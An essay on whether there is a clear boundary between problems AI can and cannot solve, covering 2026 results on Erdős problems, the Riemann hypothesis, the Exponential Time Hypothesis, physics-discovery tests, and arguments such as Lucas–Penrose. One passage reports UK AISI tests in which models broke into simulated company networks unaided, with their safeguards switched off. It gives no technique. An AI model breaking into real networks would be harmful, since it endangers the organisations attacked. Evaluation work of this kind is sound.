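OpenAI disclosed more in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 problems came from about 4,000 the model had attempted. OpenAI said the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Without a fixed list of problems, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference came from harder problems.

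The costs are also easier to estimate. Leech and colleagues put the average at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the average for the 372 results rises to about 11 times that once failures are included, or $1,100 to $11,000. The upper end is close to the $10,000 per solution in Epoch AI's official run. The average may not apply to the most impressive results, since OpenAI said at least one of them hadn't come from its standard procedure.

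It remains hard to judge how much people helped, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results. A prompt can contain only the problem, or it can suggest the key idea of the proof. As for correctness, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

The best-known case of contamination, in which a solution is already in the literature, happened in October 2025, when an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had in fact found existing solutions that Bloom's website didn't yet list, which was useful but didn't solve an open problem.

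Adamczewski and Bloom argue that a fixed benchmark resolves every objection except contamination, and that using open problems resolves that one too. This is mostly right for Epoch AI's official runs. All the models face the same problems, every attempt has the same published budget, every failure counts in the score, and nobody can give hints along the way. None of this applies to solutions from outside those runs, which now make up much of the list.

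Using open problems only partly removes contamination, because a model's training data may still include a proof of something very similar. In First Proof's second round, one contributor had previously published the solution to a related problem. Three systems solved the new problem by adapting that proof, and several solutions copied its wording and even its labels without citing it. These still count as successes, since people also adapt old proofs, but they required less originality than the word "unpublished" suggests.

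The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a stricter control, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) calls the "AlphaZero Test". A theorem-proving system would get only an elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, a deep result from the 20th century, and would have to prove or disprove it without outside data or theory. This would measure invention more directly. But it would be of little use for testing today's language models, which learn from the literature, and human mathematicians don't work under such conditions either.

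### The Riemann hypothesis as a test named in advance

People can dismiss a surprising success by saying that the problem must have been easier than it looked, but this is harder if they agreed beforehand that solving it would be significant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people had picked the Riemann hypothesis beforehand more often than any other possible warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This is Yudkowsky's recollection, written after the proof, and not a count. Nobody had set rules for the test, such as how much help a person could give.

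Forecasts are a better record because they are dated. In July 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s. A week before the announcement, their estimate was 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't update their predictions, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. Claude did no better when asked about the chance of a proof within 40 days. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

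There had been some warning in October, when OpenAI's release included a proof that the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have real part exactly 1/2. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. Alpöge's timeline of the proof also begins with an OpenAI result, announced on 6 October, and ends less than six weeks later.

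The proof is correct. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library as having "full confidence" in it. Its correctness does not settle whether anyone can understand it.

Yudkowsky argues that the result removes an earlier doubt, that AI might only be solving the famous problems that happened to suit it. The result does weaken that doubt, because the Riemann hypothesis was already the best-known problem in the field, so a company couldn't have chosen it after the fact. But AI companies can try all the famous problems, and the first ones solved will still tend to be those that suit AI best. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, is still open.

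The result also doesn't show that AI could have found the proof alone. Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guiding Claude to the right place to apply them. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge. Alpöge is an expert in number theory, and someone without that knowledge might not have known where to start. By Epoch AI's standard, the proof would probably count as "human + AI". A fair test of AI alone would give several models only the problem statement and the same budget, but it wouldn't work on a model that has already read the proof.

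Yudkowsky draws the much broader conclusion that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case because Lean catches mistakes with so little effort. An experiment in AI research may take weeks and still give an unclear result. METR's November finding that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful also suggests that ability in mathematics doesn't carry over automatically. His argument is stronger for the parts of AI research that do have quick, reliable tests, such as making a program run faster.

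Forecasters may since have overcorrected. Within a week, prediction-market odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the old figure was too low but calls the change an overreaction. One proof is good evidence that AI can solve old, famous problems, but much weaker evidence about when any other particular problem will be solved.

### A simulated network

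The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has had a similar experience outside mathematics. It builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built a series of harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December both models had broken into the hardest network in every completed run.

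Like an open problem, this test had no intended answer for a model to find, because AISI had deliberately left no way into the network. But it was easy to check whether a model had succeeded.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict them, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't show that they could break into a well-run company. Still, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". A test that one model always fails and the next always passes gives little warning of progress, so testers also need to record how far a model gets before it fails.

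## Whether there is one boundary

No ordering by difficulty has cleanly separated the questions AI can answer from those it can't. There might still be a boundary between recognisable kinds of question, which would let a mathematician tell beforehand whether AI could solve a new problem. People proposed several such divisions during 2026, mostly for mathematics, and new results tested some of them within weeks.

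### Are counterexamples easier for AI?

The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considered one such division in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written in August, soon after OpenAI announced its ten results. He noticed that nearly all of the most famous problems models had solved were settled by counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object that disproves a claim about all objects of its type. Models disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures this way, as well as two of the ten August problems, one about algebraic structures called groups and one about colouring networks. Models could also prove hard theorems, but their best theorems were mostly less impressive than their best counterexamples.

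Before accepting that models are especially good at finding counterexamples, Gowers wanted a definition of "counterexample" and a reason why models would be good at finding them. The term is surprisingly hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The negation is that for every number *N*, some odd number greater than *N* is not such a sum. Vinogradov showed that this fails for one particular *N*, so by the obvious definition he found a counterexample to the negation. No mathematician would call it that, because the choice of *N* was incidental and all the work went into finding the three primes.

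Gowers compares this with a result by Gluskin from 1981, about how much one has to distort one *n*-dimensional space to turn it into another. With *d*(*X*, *Y*) for that amount of distortion, the two results are:

- Vinogradov: there is an *N* such that, for every odd *n* ≥ *N*, there are primes *p*, *q* and *r* with *p* + *q* + *r* = *n*.
- Gluskin: there is a *c* > 0 such that, for every *n*, there are *n*-dimensional spaces *X* and *Y* with *d*(*X*, *Y*) ≥ *cn*.

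Vinogradov's and Gluskin's results have the same logical form, but mathematicians regard the first as a theorem and the second as an example. Gowers's explanation is that anyone can write down two *n*-dimensional spaces, and the hard part is making them very different. For Vinogradov, getting the primes to add up to exactly *n* was the whole problem. So classifying a result requires knowing where the difficulty was. People may not know that yet for an unsolved problem, so the category is a poor way to predict what AI will solve.

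Whether people call something a "counterexample" also depends on what they believed. Gowers thinks mathematicians use the word when an object disproves something they had good reason to expect. Many people had expected the August result on colouring networks to go the other way, so they saw it as a counterexample, but Gowers saw it as just an example because he had once worked towards what turned out to be the correct answer.

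Mathematicians' beliefs affect which answers they have already looked for, though they shouldn't affect a model's ability. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) points out that most mathematicians expected the unit distance conjecture to be true and tried to prove it. An expert in algebraic number theory who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but people with that expertise had no reason to work on the problem. AI may have found so many counterexamples partly because people hadn't looked for them.

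### Search and "nose"

Gowers suspects that models are very good at a style of search that suits many counterexamples. They can draw on a lot of mathematics and work fast, so they can try many fairly standard ideas until one works. He lists eight ways of finding an example. Four seem to suit this style, such as running through a stock of standard objects or picking an object at random. Three others need a sense of whether an approach is making progress, such as guessing an object, working out why it fails and improving the guess.

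He calls this sense "nose", and thought in August that models didn't quite have it. GPT-5.6 Pro often responded that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This seemed promising at first, but after five such reductions he saw no obvious progress. Nose may be hard for models to learn because published proofs leave out the dead ends. Models also need it less than people do, because they can explore more dead ends.

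Some invented numbers show why nose might matter. Suppose that each step of a proof offers ten plausible ideas and only one of them works. A three-step proof has 1,000 possible routes, and a fast model can try them all. A ten-step proof has ten billion. A mathematician who can reliably discard eight of the wrong ideas at each step has only 1,024 routes to explore in the ten-step proof. On this view, the problems that stay hard for AI are those with long proofs and many plausible wrong ideas, whether the result is a theorem or a counterexample.

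This boundary is more plausible but hard to use, because nobody knows how many wrong turns an unsolved problem has. Gowers also concedes that the idea is difficult to test, since what looks like deep thought may come from a paper in the training data. He suggests testing weaker models that have seen less of the literature, on specially chosen problems.

Gowers proposed a sign that AI had reached human level on a much wider class of problems. The AI would prove theorems by methods that were new and surprising, hard to find by accident, and natural in hindsight. His example of such a proof is the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which is about how many points can be chosen from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The solution greatly improved on the best previous result, used a method he had never thought of trying, and led to a burst of work by other mathematicians.

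### The theorems that followed

Gowers had reasoned that models couldn't yet be better than people at all of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would already have produced a flood of results. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released papers on 372 problems. That argument no longer works, but the release doesn't prove that models are better at all of mathematics, since the model had failed on about nine in ten of the problems it attempted.

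Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results (21%). The most celebrated result was a theorem, the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which concerns zeros of the zeta function. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said it would have earned a person "an instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026)). The Riemann hypothesis itself, proved in November, is also a theorem, so Gowers's observation about the most famous results was out of date within about three months.

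The 21% figure doesn't show whether models are better at finding counterexamples than proofs, because that depends on how many of the 4,000 attempted problems had a counterexample. If 400 did, the model succeeded on 20% of those and 8% of the rest. If 1,200 did, it succeeded on 6.5% of those and 10.5% of the rest, so it was better at proofs. Even a full list of the failures wouldn't show how many had one, since nobody knows which of the unsolved conjectures are false.

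Gowers's account of search has held up better. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require them. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". One would expect this from a system with wide knowledge and many attempts. The proof meets only part of Gowers's test, because the result was surprising but used familiar ideas.

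It is too early to apply the test to the Riemann hypothesis. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) puts the proof at around 17 million lines of Lean, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". People can't find a method natural in hindsight until they understand it, so Gowers's sign could appear long after AI has the ability it is supposed to reveal. It might never appear if AI gets equally far by methods people find ugly. Its absence is therefore weak evidence of a limit.

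Schneier on Security proposed a different division in August. It said AI had produced counterexamples and applied known techniques in new places, but hadn't built a substantial new theory to solve a problem. The first two categories overlap, since the unit distance result belongs to both, and much of what human mathematicians do is also applying known techniques in new places. The claim about new theory is more useful because a single result could refute it. The quasi-Riemann proof didn't refute it, and nobody understands the Riemann proof well enough to say whether it does.

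### Why no frontier is visible

In early September, Tao argued that there was no definite frontier between the problems AI can solve and those it can't. Some problems are certainly too hard for AI, because problems can be arbitrarily hard and some are undecidable. But in many areas AI had flattened the differences in difficulty that mathematicians used to rely on to find promising problems. Tao said the frontier was so hard to see because the technology changes quickly and AI companies don't disclose their failures or how they reached their successes.

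The Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly a boundary can go out of date. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on it. Someone drawing a boundary that month would reasonably have put the problem far out of reach, but the proof came three months later.

When AI developers don't disclose failures, outsiders have to rely on rumour. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on hearsay that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten August solutions, a success rate of 2%. The rate for October's release was 9% if partial solutions count. The difference is weak evidence of how much the models improved, because the problems weren't the same and the first figure may be wrong.

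A success rate also can't show where a boundary lies. If outsiders see only the successes, almost any theory of what AI is good at will seem to fit. They would also need to know which 3,600 or so problems the model failed, how many attempts it made at each and what those attempts cost. They could then check whether the failures cluster in particular fields, or whether the model fails more often on problems that experts consider deep than on obscure ones. If neither pattern appeared, that would be good evidence against a simple boundary.

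Disclosure wouldn't slow the technology down, so any such map would need a date and regular updates. Publishing the map might even make it go out of date sooner. Tao observed that promising problems had become the scarce resource in mathematics, and that even a rumour that someone was working on one could set off a huge AI effort to solve it. A published list of failures would probably attract the same attention.

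### Why Erdős problems fell early

The Erdős problems are an example of problems that AI turned out to be good at for several reasons at once. They tend to be easy to state, so a model needs few specialised definitions to get started, and people can translate them into Lean fairly easily. Bloom has pointed out that it also helped that the problems had been neglected.

The unit distance conjecture was well known and deep. Quanta Magazine reports that the AI solution used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within weeks, people had substantially improved the result. This suggests that experts had the skill to solve the problem but lacked the starting idea. A model trained on papers from every field is more likely to make such a connection than a specialist who has read mostly within one field.

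None of this gives a clear rule. Which problems are neglected depends on where people happened to work, and an "unexpected connection" is visible only after someone has made it. Neglect also can't explain the 17 solved problems on Bloom's hand-picked list.

### Can a computer check the answer?

On a rival account, whether a computer can check the answer to a problem matters more than the problem's subject. If it can, a developer can train a model by rewarding correct answers to huge numbers of problems without paying people to mark them. Later, the model can make many attempts at a new problem, and a program can pick out one that works.

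This "checkability" hypothesis explains why AI was soon producing famous theorems as well as counterexamples, since Lean can check both. It also fits AI's rapid progress in programming and in breaking into simulated networks, where success is easy to recognise. But it doesn't separate the mathematical problems AI can solve from those it can't. Lean could check a proof about P versus NP just as it checked the Riemann hypothesis, yet AI has solved only the Riemann hypothesis. First Proof also challenges the hypothesis, because AI systems solved most of its problems with written proofs that experts had to grade. Skills that models learn on checkable problems may carry over to others.

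The hypothesis is therefore better at predicting where AI will improve quickly than which problems AI can solve on a given date. In experimental science, it predicts fast progress where a simulator returns results in seconds, and slower progress where each experiment takes weeks. It also predicts that AI will be better at fitting data than at explaining it, since a program can measure the error of a prediction but can't easily check whether an explanation is right.

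Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, tested 11 models under the most favourable of these conditions. They built 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. In each world, an AI agent gets a limited number of rounds of experiments, up to 16 in the runs they examined most closely. It chooses where to release particles, how fast they move and when to measure them, and the results are slightly noisy. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. The agent passes only if the program is accurate on new particles and an AI judge with an expert's marking guide gives the explanation at least nine out of ten.

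Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five. GPT-5.5 passed 22% on a single attempt and 36% within five. GPT-5.5 made the more accurate predictions, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers. This pattern fits the hypothesis, since GPT-5.5 was strongest at prediction, which a program can score. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores describe the first half of 2026 at best.

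The models failed often even though the simulator returned results automatically, partly because an agent can check its law only against the measurements it chose to make, while the tester checks it on new particles. In one world, the force changes over time, and an agent that measures at too few moments can fit a constant force without noticing the error. Lean, by contrast, rejects an invalid step before the model submits its proof. So the hypothesis should probably be narrower: AI gets good at tasks where it can check its *own* answer easily and thoroughly.

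Wiemann and colleagues then examined the failures of the two best models, Opus and GPT-5.5, on 11 of the worlds. Opus's predictions missed the accuracy threshold in 30 of its 55 runs, and GPT-5.5's missed it in 20 of 55. The researchers had Opus sort these failures by main cause. The counts are rough because Opus was partly judging its own work.

| Main cause | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
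| Program mishandled particles that came very close together | 2 | 8 |
| Experiments couldn't distinguish between rival laws | 8 | 1 |
| Program didn't match the model's own explanation | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warning signs from the curve-fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped experimenting at the wrong time | 3 | 0 |

Better automatic checks could probably catch the 15 failures in which the program was at fault. They would help less with the 15 in which the model never considered the right kind of law, because a check can reject the laws the model tries but can't suggest a new kind.

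Both models did much better with five attempts than with one, which Wiemann and colleagues take as a sign that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, could raise the scores. They caution that higher scores after such training wouldn't show that the skill carries over to science in general. If a later model passes all 22 worlds, the interpretation of that result will depend heavily on whether its developer trained it on similar ones.

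### What one failure predicts

The same 50 failures differ in how well they predict results on other questions. In four of the 11 worlds, both models failed every run. All 20 of GPT-5.5's failures were in those four worlds, and it met the accuracy threshold in every run in the other seven. A tester who saw GPT-5.5 fail once in a world could have predicted that its other four runs there would fail, and that all five of Opus's would too.

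Two of these worlds had hidden structure. In one, the particles carried three different hidden charges, but the AI proposed a single charge for every particle in all ten runs. In the other, ten invisible objects pulled on the visible ones, and the AI did not suggest in any run that they existed. In one run, Opus measured an acceleration near the invisible objects 6.7 times what its theory allowed, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. These failures suggest a shared weakness, so testers should expect trouble in other worlds with hidden structure.

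Opus's other ten failures were spread across 35 runs. In one, it stopped after two of the 16 rounds and missed that the force changed over time. A tester can learn from that failure that Opus sometimes stops too early, but little about whether it can discover a changing force.

However, failing on every run doesn't prove that a weakness is broad. In a world with a simple inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the right law and still failed. The test included a particle heading straight through the source, where the force becomes infinite, and the submitted programs couldn't handle it. This failure predicts trouble with near-collisions, not with discovering laws.

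Failure on one question is a good predictor of failure on others only if they share its cause. The most direct way to find the cause is to change one thing in the question at a time, as Nezhurina and colleagues did with Alice's family and Malek and colleagues did with the chameleons. Knowing only how difficult a question is does little to identify the cause.

Vatter's *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* gives an example from September 2025. First-year students have to prove that any *n* + 1 numbers chosen from 1 to 2*n* + 1 include two with no common factor above 1. GPT-5-Instant, the fast version of GPT-5, failed in dozens of attempts. It usually put the numbers into pairs, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, with 2*n* + 1 left over. If the chosen numbers include a whole pair, the proof is finished, because consecutive numbers never share a factor above 1. But the model either forgot the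 leftover number or claimed that an odd number never shares a factor with an even one, which is false for 9 and 6. The missing step is short. If the chosen numbers include no whole pair, they must include the leftover number and either 1 or 2, neither of which shares a factor above 1 with an odd number.

The same model could outline a correct proof that half of all primes have the form *x*² + 3*y*², which takes a student years of courses to reach. People learn advanced number theory by mastering the basics first, so a student who thought that odd and even numbers never share a factor would have no chance at the harder problem. The model evidently learned it differently. The slower version of GPT-5, which reasons before answering, usually solved the first-year problem within a couple of minutes. So the failure was highly repeatable, but it didn't predict failure on harder problems or by a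 closely related model.

Failing a question does predict failing a harder one when the harder one includes the first as a step. The shortest solution to the nine-disk Tower of Hanoi moves a stack of eight disks twice, so a model that can't move eight disks correctly can't move nine. But 127 × 82, which GPT-5.2 got wrong, isn't a step in 128 × 83. In much paid work, as in the tower, harder tasks include easier ones. A model that misreads dates on invoices will have trouble with every longer job that depends on those dates, however well it does the rest.

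Even then, there may be a way around the step. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether any procedure can determine which equations have a solution in fractions. It had stayed open because nobody could find a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model settled the problem without one. Someone who had seen the model fail to find that formula could have wrongly concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

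## Which problems could stay human-only

Most of the limits described so far moved as models improved. A problem is more likely to stay with people if no computer can ever solve it, or if it needs a person by definition. Many problems that people have called human-only met neither condition, and AI just hadn't solved them yet.

### Undecidable problems

A problem is undecidable if no computer program can answer every case of it correctly. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof goes back to Alan Turing in 1936:

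1. Suppose there is a program, HALTS, that takes any program and any input and always outputs the right answer, "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use HALTS to write another program, CONTRARY. Given the code of a program P, CONTRARY runs HALTS to predict what P does when its input is its own code. If the prediction is "stops", CONTRARY loops forever. If it is "runs forever", CONTRARY stops.
3. Run CONTRARY on its own code. If HALTS predicts that it stops, it runs forever. If HALTS predicts that it runs forever, it stops.
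4. HALTS is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

The proof makes no assumption about how HALTS works, so it covers AI models of any size. It also covers people, if a computer could in principle reproduce their reasoning. People can tell that many particular programs will stop, but so can computers. To have an advantage, people would need a method that works for every program, and there is no sign that they have one. For example, one can write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops if it finds one. For more than 160 years, nobody could say whether that program would stop. In November, a person working with AI showed that it won't.

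Undecidability can't give us the simplest question AI fails either, because it is a property of infinite families of questions. If the question is whether one particular program ever stops, then either a program that always outputs "stops" or one that always outputs "runs forever" answers it correctly. A single statement can be impossible to prove from a particular set of axioms, but then people can't prove it from those axioms either.

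### The Lucas–Penrose argument

People would have an advantage if human thought went beyond computation. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made the best-known argument that it does in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), using a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In a retrospect on the paper, Lucas (2003) admits that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more directly to machines. But Gödel's theorem gave him a sentence that people can apparently see to be true.

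A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed that for any formal system *S* that can do basic arithmetic, we can write a sentence that in effect means "*S* can't prove this sentence". *S* would contradict itself if it proved this sentence, so if *S* is consistent, it can't prove it, and the sentence is therefore true.

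The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives Lucas's reasoning roughly as follows:

1. A machine has fixed starting assumptions and fixed types of operation, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system *S*.
2. If *S* is consistent and can do basic arithmetic, the machine can't prove the Gödel sentence of *S*.
3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
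4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, so the person's mind isn't that machine.
5. The same reasoning works for any other machine, so the mind isn't a machine at all.

Adding the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because that makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence.

The trouble is in step 3. Gödel's theorem shows that the sentence is true *if* *S* is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To know that the sentence is simply true, a person has to know that *S* is consistent, and nobody knows that about an *S* that is supposed to match a whole human mind. Gödel's second theorem adds to the problem by showing that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before the paper came out.

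Lucas replied that mathematicians can sometimes prove a system consistent from outside, as Gerhard Gentzen did for elementary number theory. But an outside proof needs assumptions that must themselves be consistent, and it isn't clear how people could step outside their own minds. Lucas also denied that people are inconsistent machines, because their contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies" and people drop them once they notice them. That seems right, but the same defense applies equally to a language model. A model also contradicts itself by mistake, so its output isn't a list of theorems from a consistent system, and it can write out Gödel's reasoning just as a logician does.

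Other replies grant more to Lucas. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that writing a system's Gödel sentence takes a thorough understanding of that system. If a system matches a human mind, it may be too complicated for anyone to write its Gödel sentence. Whiteley's reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), calls Lucas's argument a "logical conjuring-trick" and offers the counterexample "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can assert this sentence without contradiction, but nobody would conclude that Lucas has a different kind of mind from everyone else.

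The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and revised it in 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of the later version, which goes as follows. Suppose a formal system *F* captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so *F* is sound, and so is *F*′, which is *F* plus the assumption that I am *F*. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true, but *F*′ can't prove it. Since *F*′ was supposed to capture everything I could work out on the assumption that I am *F*, I am not *F*. This version requires me to know that my reasoning is sound, which is at least as doubtful as knowing that it is consistent. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) reviews both versions and concludes that Gödel's theorems alone don't show that the mind is more than a machine.

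Even if the argument worked, it wouldn't identify a problem that only humans can solve. It would show that every machine has a sentence it can't prove, called its Gödel sentence, but a second machine could prove that sentence by having it as an axiom. Lucas wrote in 1990 that he wasn't claiming the mind was "uniformly better" than a machine, only better in one respect.

### Problems that take too long

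A computer could solve some problems in principle but might need longer than the age of the universe. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, because it has only 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible one, and there are far too many to try.

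Finding the 300 friends is no easier for a person than for a computer. This kind of difficulty comes from the number of steps, and people take steps much more slowly than computers do. People often get around it with shortcuts that work in typical cases, and programs use shortcuts too. A driver, for example, can plan a good delivery route without comparing every possible one.

Researchers also haven't proved that such problems need so many steps. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Researchers have instead relied on unproven assumptions about difficulty, and one of the most important turned out to be false in October 2026.

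That assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a version of the satisfiability puzzles in which each clause of the formula has three terms. With *n* true-or-false variables, there are 2^*n* combinations to try. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* > 0. If so, each extra variable multiplies the work by at least a fixed factor. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, by showing that a fast method for one of them would solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows.

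On 26 October, OpenAI announced a method that an internal model had found. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time, leaving out less important factors, as

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)).

For large enough *n*, this exponent is smaller than *cn* for any fixed *c*, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic also had a refutation. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model had found the core of that refutation ten days earlier, using 14 million output tokens and no human input.

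The improvement is real but tiny. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the exponent at 65,536 variables is still *n*, which is no better than trying every combination. It falls to *n*/2 only at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77. Szeider used the paper's actual settings in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger formula. The method also gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

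So a presumed limit on all computers turned out to be false, but no practical problem became easier. The many results that depended on the hypothesis may still be true, but they have lost their justification. Anyone who claims that a task is too hard for any computer should therefore say whether that is proven or only assumed. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in such assumptions, but that computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove them soon. He named a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the unique games conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. In October 2026, AI refuted the stronger hypothesis less than three weeks after OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture. *Open No More* (Fortnow,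 2026) lists that proof among the month's results.

Fortnow still doesn't expect to see a proof about P versus NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". To prove that P and NP differ, someone would have to show that every possible fast method fails, including every neural network of manageable size, and he sees no good approach. Patrick, a reader commenting on Computational Complexity, replied that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, must once have looked just as hopeless. Its proof had to rule out every possible arrangement, and people eventually found one using techniques that didn't exist when Kepler posed the problem. Patrick is right that having to rule out infinitely many possibilities isn't a special obstacle, since most theorems do that. The lack of a good approach is a better reason for doubt, but it applies to people as well as AI, so it doesn't make P versus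 NP a human-only problem.

### "AI-complete" problems and the AI effect

In the 1980s, Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" for problems that supposedly need general intelligence, such as understanding language or recognising what is in a picture. The term is modelled on "NP-complete", the name for a large family of problems that includes the one about Facebook friends. A fast method for any of those would give a fast method for all of them. In his 1987 doctoral dissertation, Erik Mueller similarly claimed that solving one AI-complete problem would solve the rest.

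An efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem would provably give efficient algorithms for all of them. The similar idea that solving one AI-complete problem would solve the rest was only a guess, and machine translation is good evidence against it. Translation was once considered AI-complete, but GPT-4 could translate well between many languages while still giving wrong answers when asked how many sisters Alice's brother has.

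Websites put the same idea to practical use with CAPTCHAs, tests meant to let people in and keep programs out. The usual one showed distorted letters for the visitor to type. In 2003, Luis von Ahn and three colleagues argued that such a test would be useful whether or not programs could pass it. If programs failed, websites would be safe, and if somebody wrote a program that passed, they would have solved a hard problem in AI. By 2014, Google's software could read the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Google then began to rely more on how visitors behaved on the page, which gives evidence that a person is present without requiring them to do something only a person can do.

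Once AI solves a problem that people thought required intelligence, they often decide that the problem never required it, which is called the AI effect. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people say that nobody ever doubted AI could do the latest thing, then name a new thing that would really impress them. He says that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem as a sign that it was time to panic.

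Dropping a test can be reasonable. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and people learned that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. But someone who drops a test should explain what it failed to measure and name the next test before AI passes it.

The AI effect also makes any current list of human-only problems look more convincing than it should, because people cross off the problems AI has solved and leave only those it can't do yet. Checking how older lists have fared is more informative. In 2022, Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed unable to add up a large set of numbers, and that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his own informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs themselves within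 five years. He has given up predicting what it will prove next, although he still thinks P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

### Denning on tacit knowledge

The computer scientist Peter Denning argues that AI will never solve some of the remaining problems because computers can't have tacit knowledge. This is what people know but can't put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle or when a joke would be tactless. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's announcement of his book *Turing's Mistake*, summarises his argument. A computer can only work on data and instructions that someone has encoded in a physical form. People can't encode tacit knowledge because they can't articulate it, and Denning concludes that computers can't reach human-level intelligence without it.

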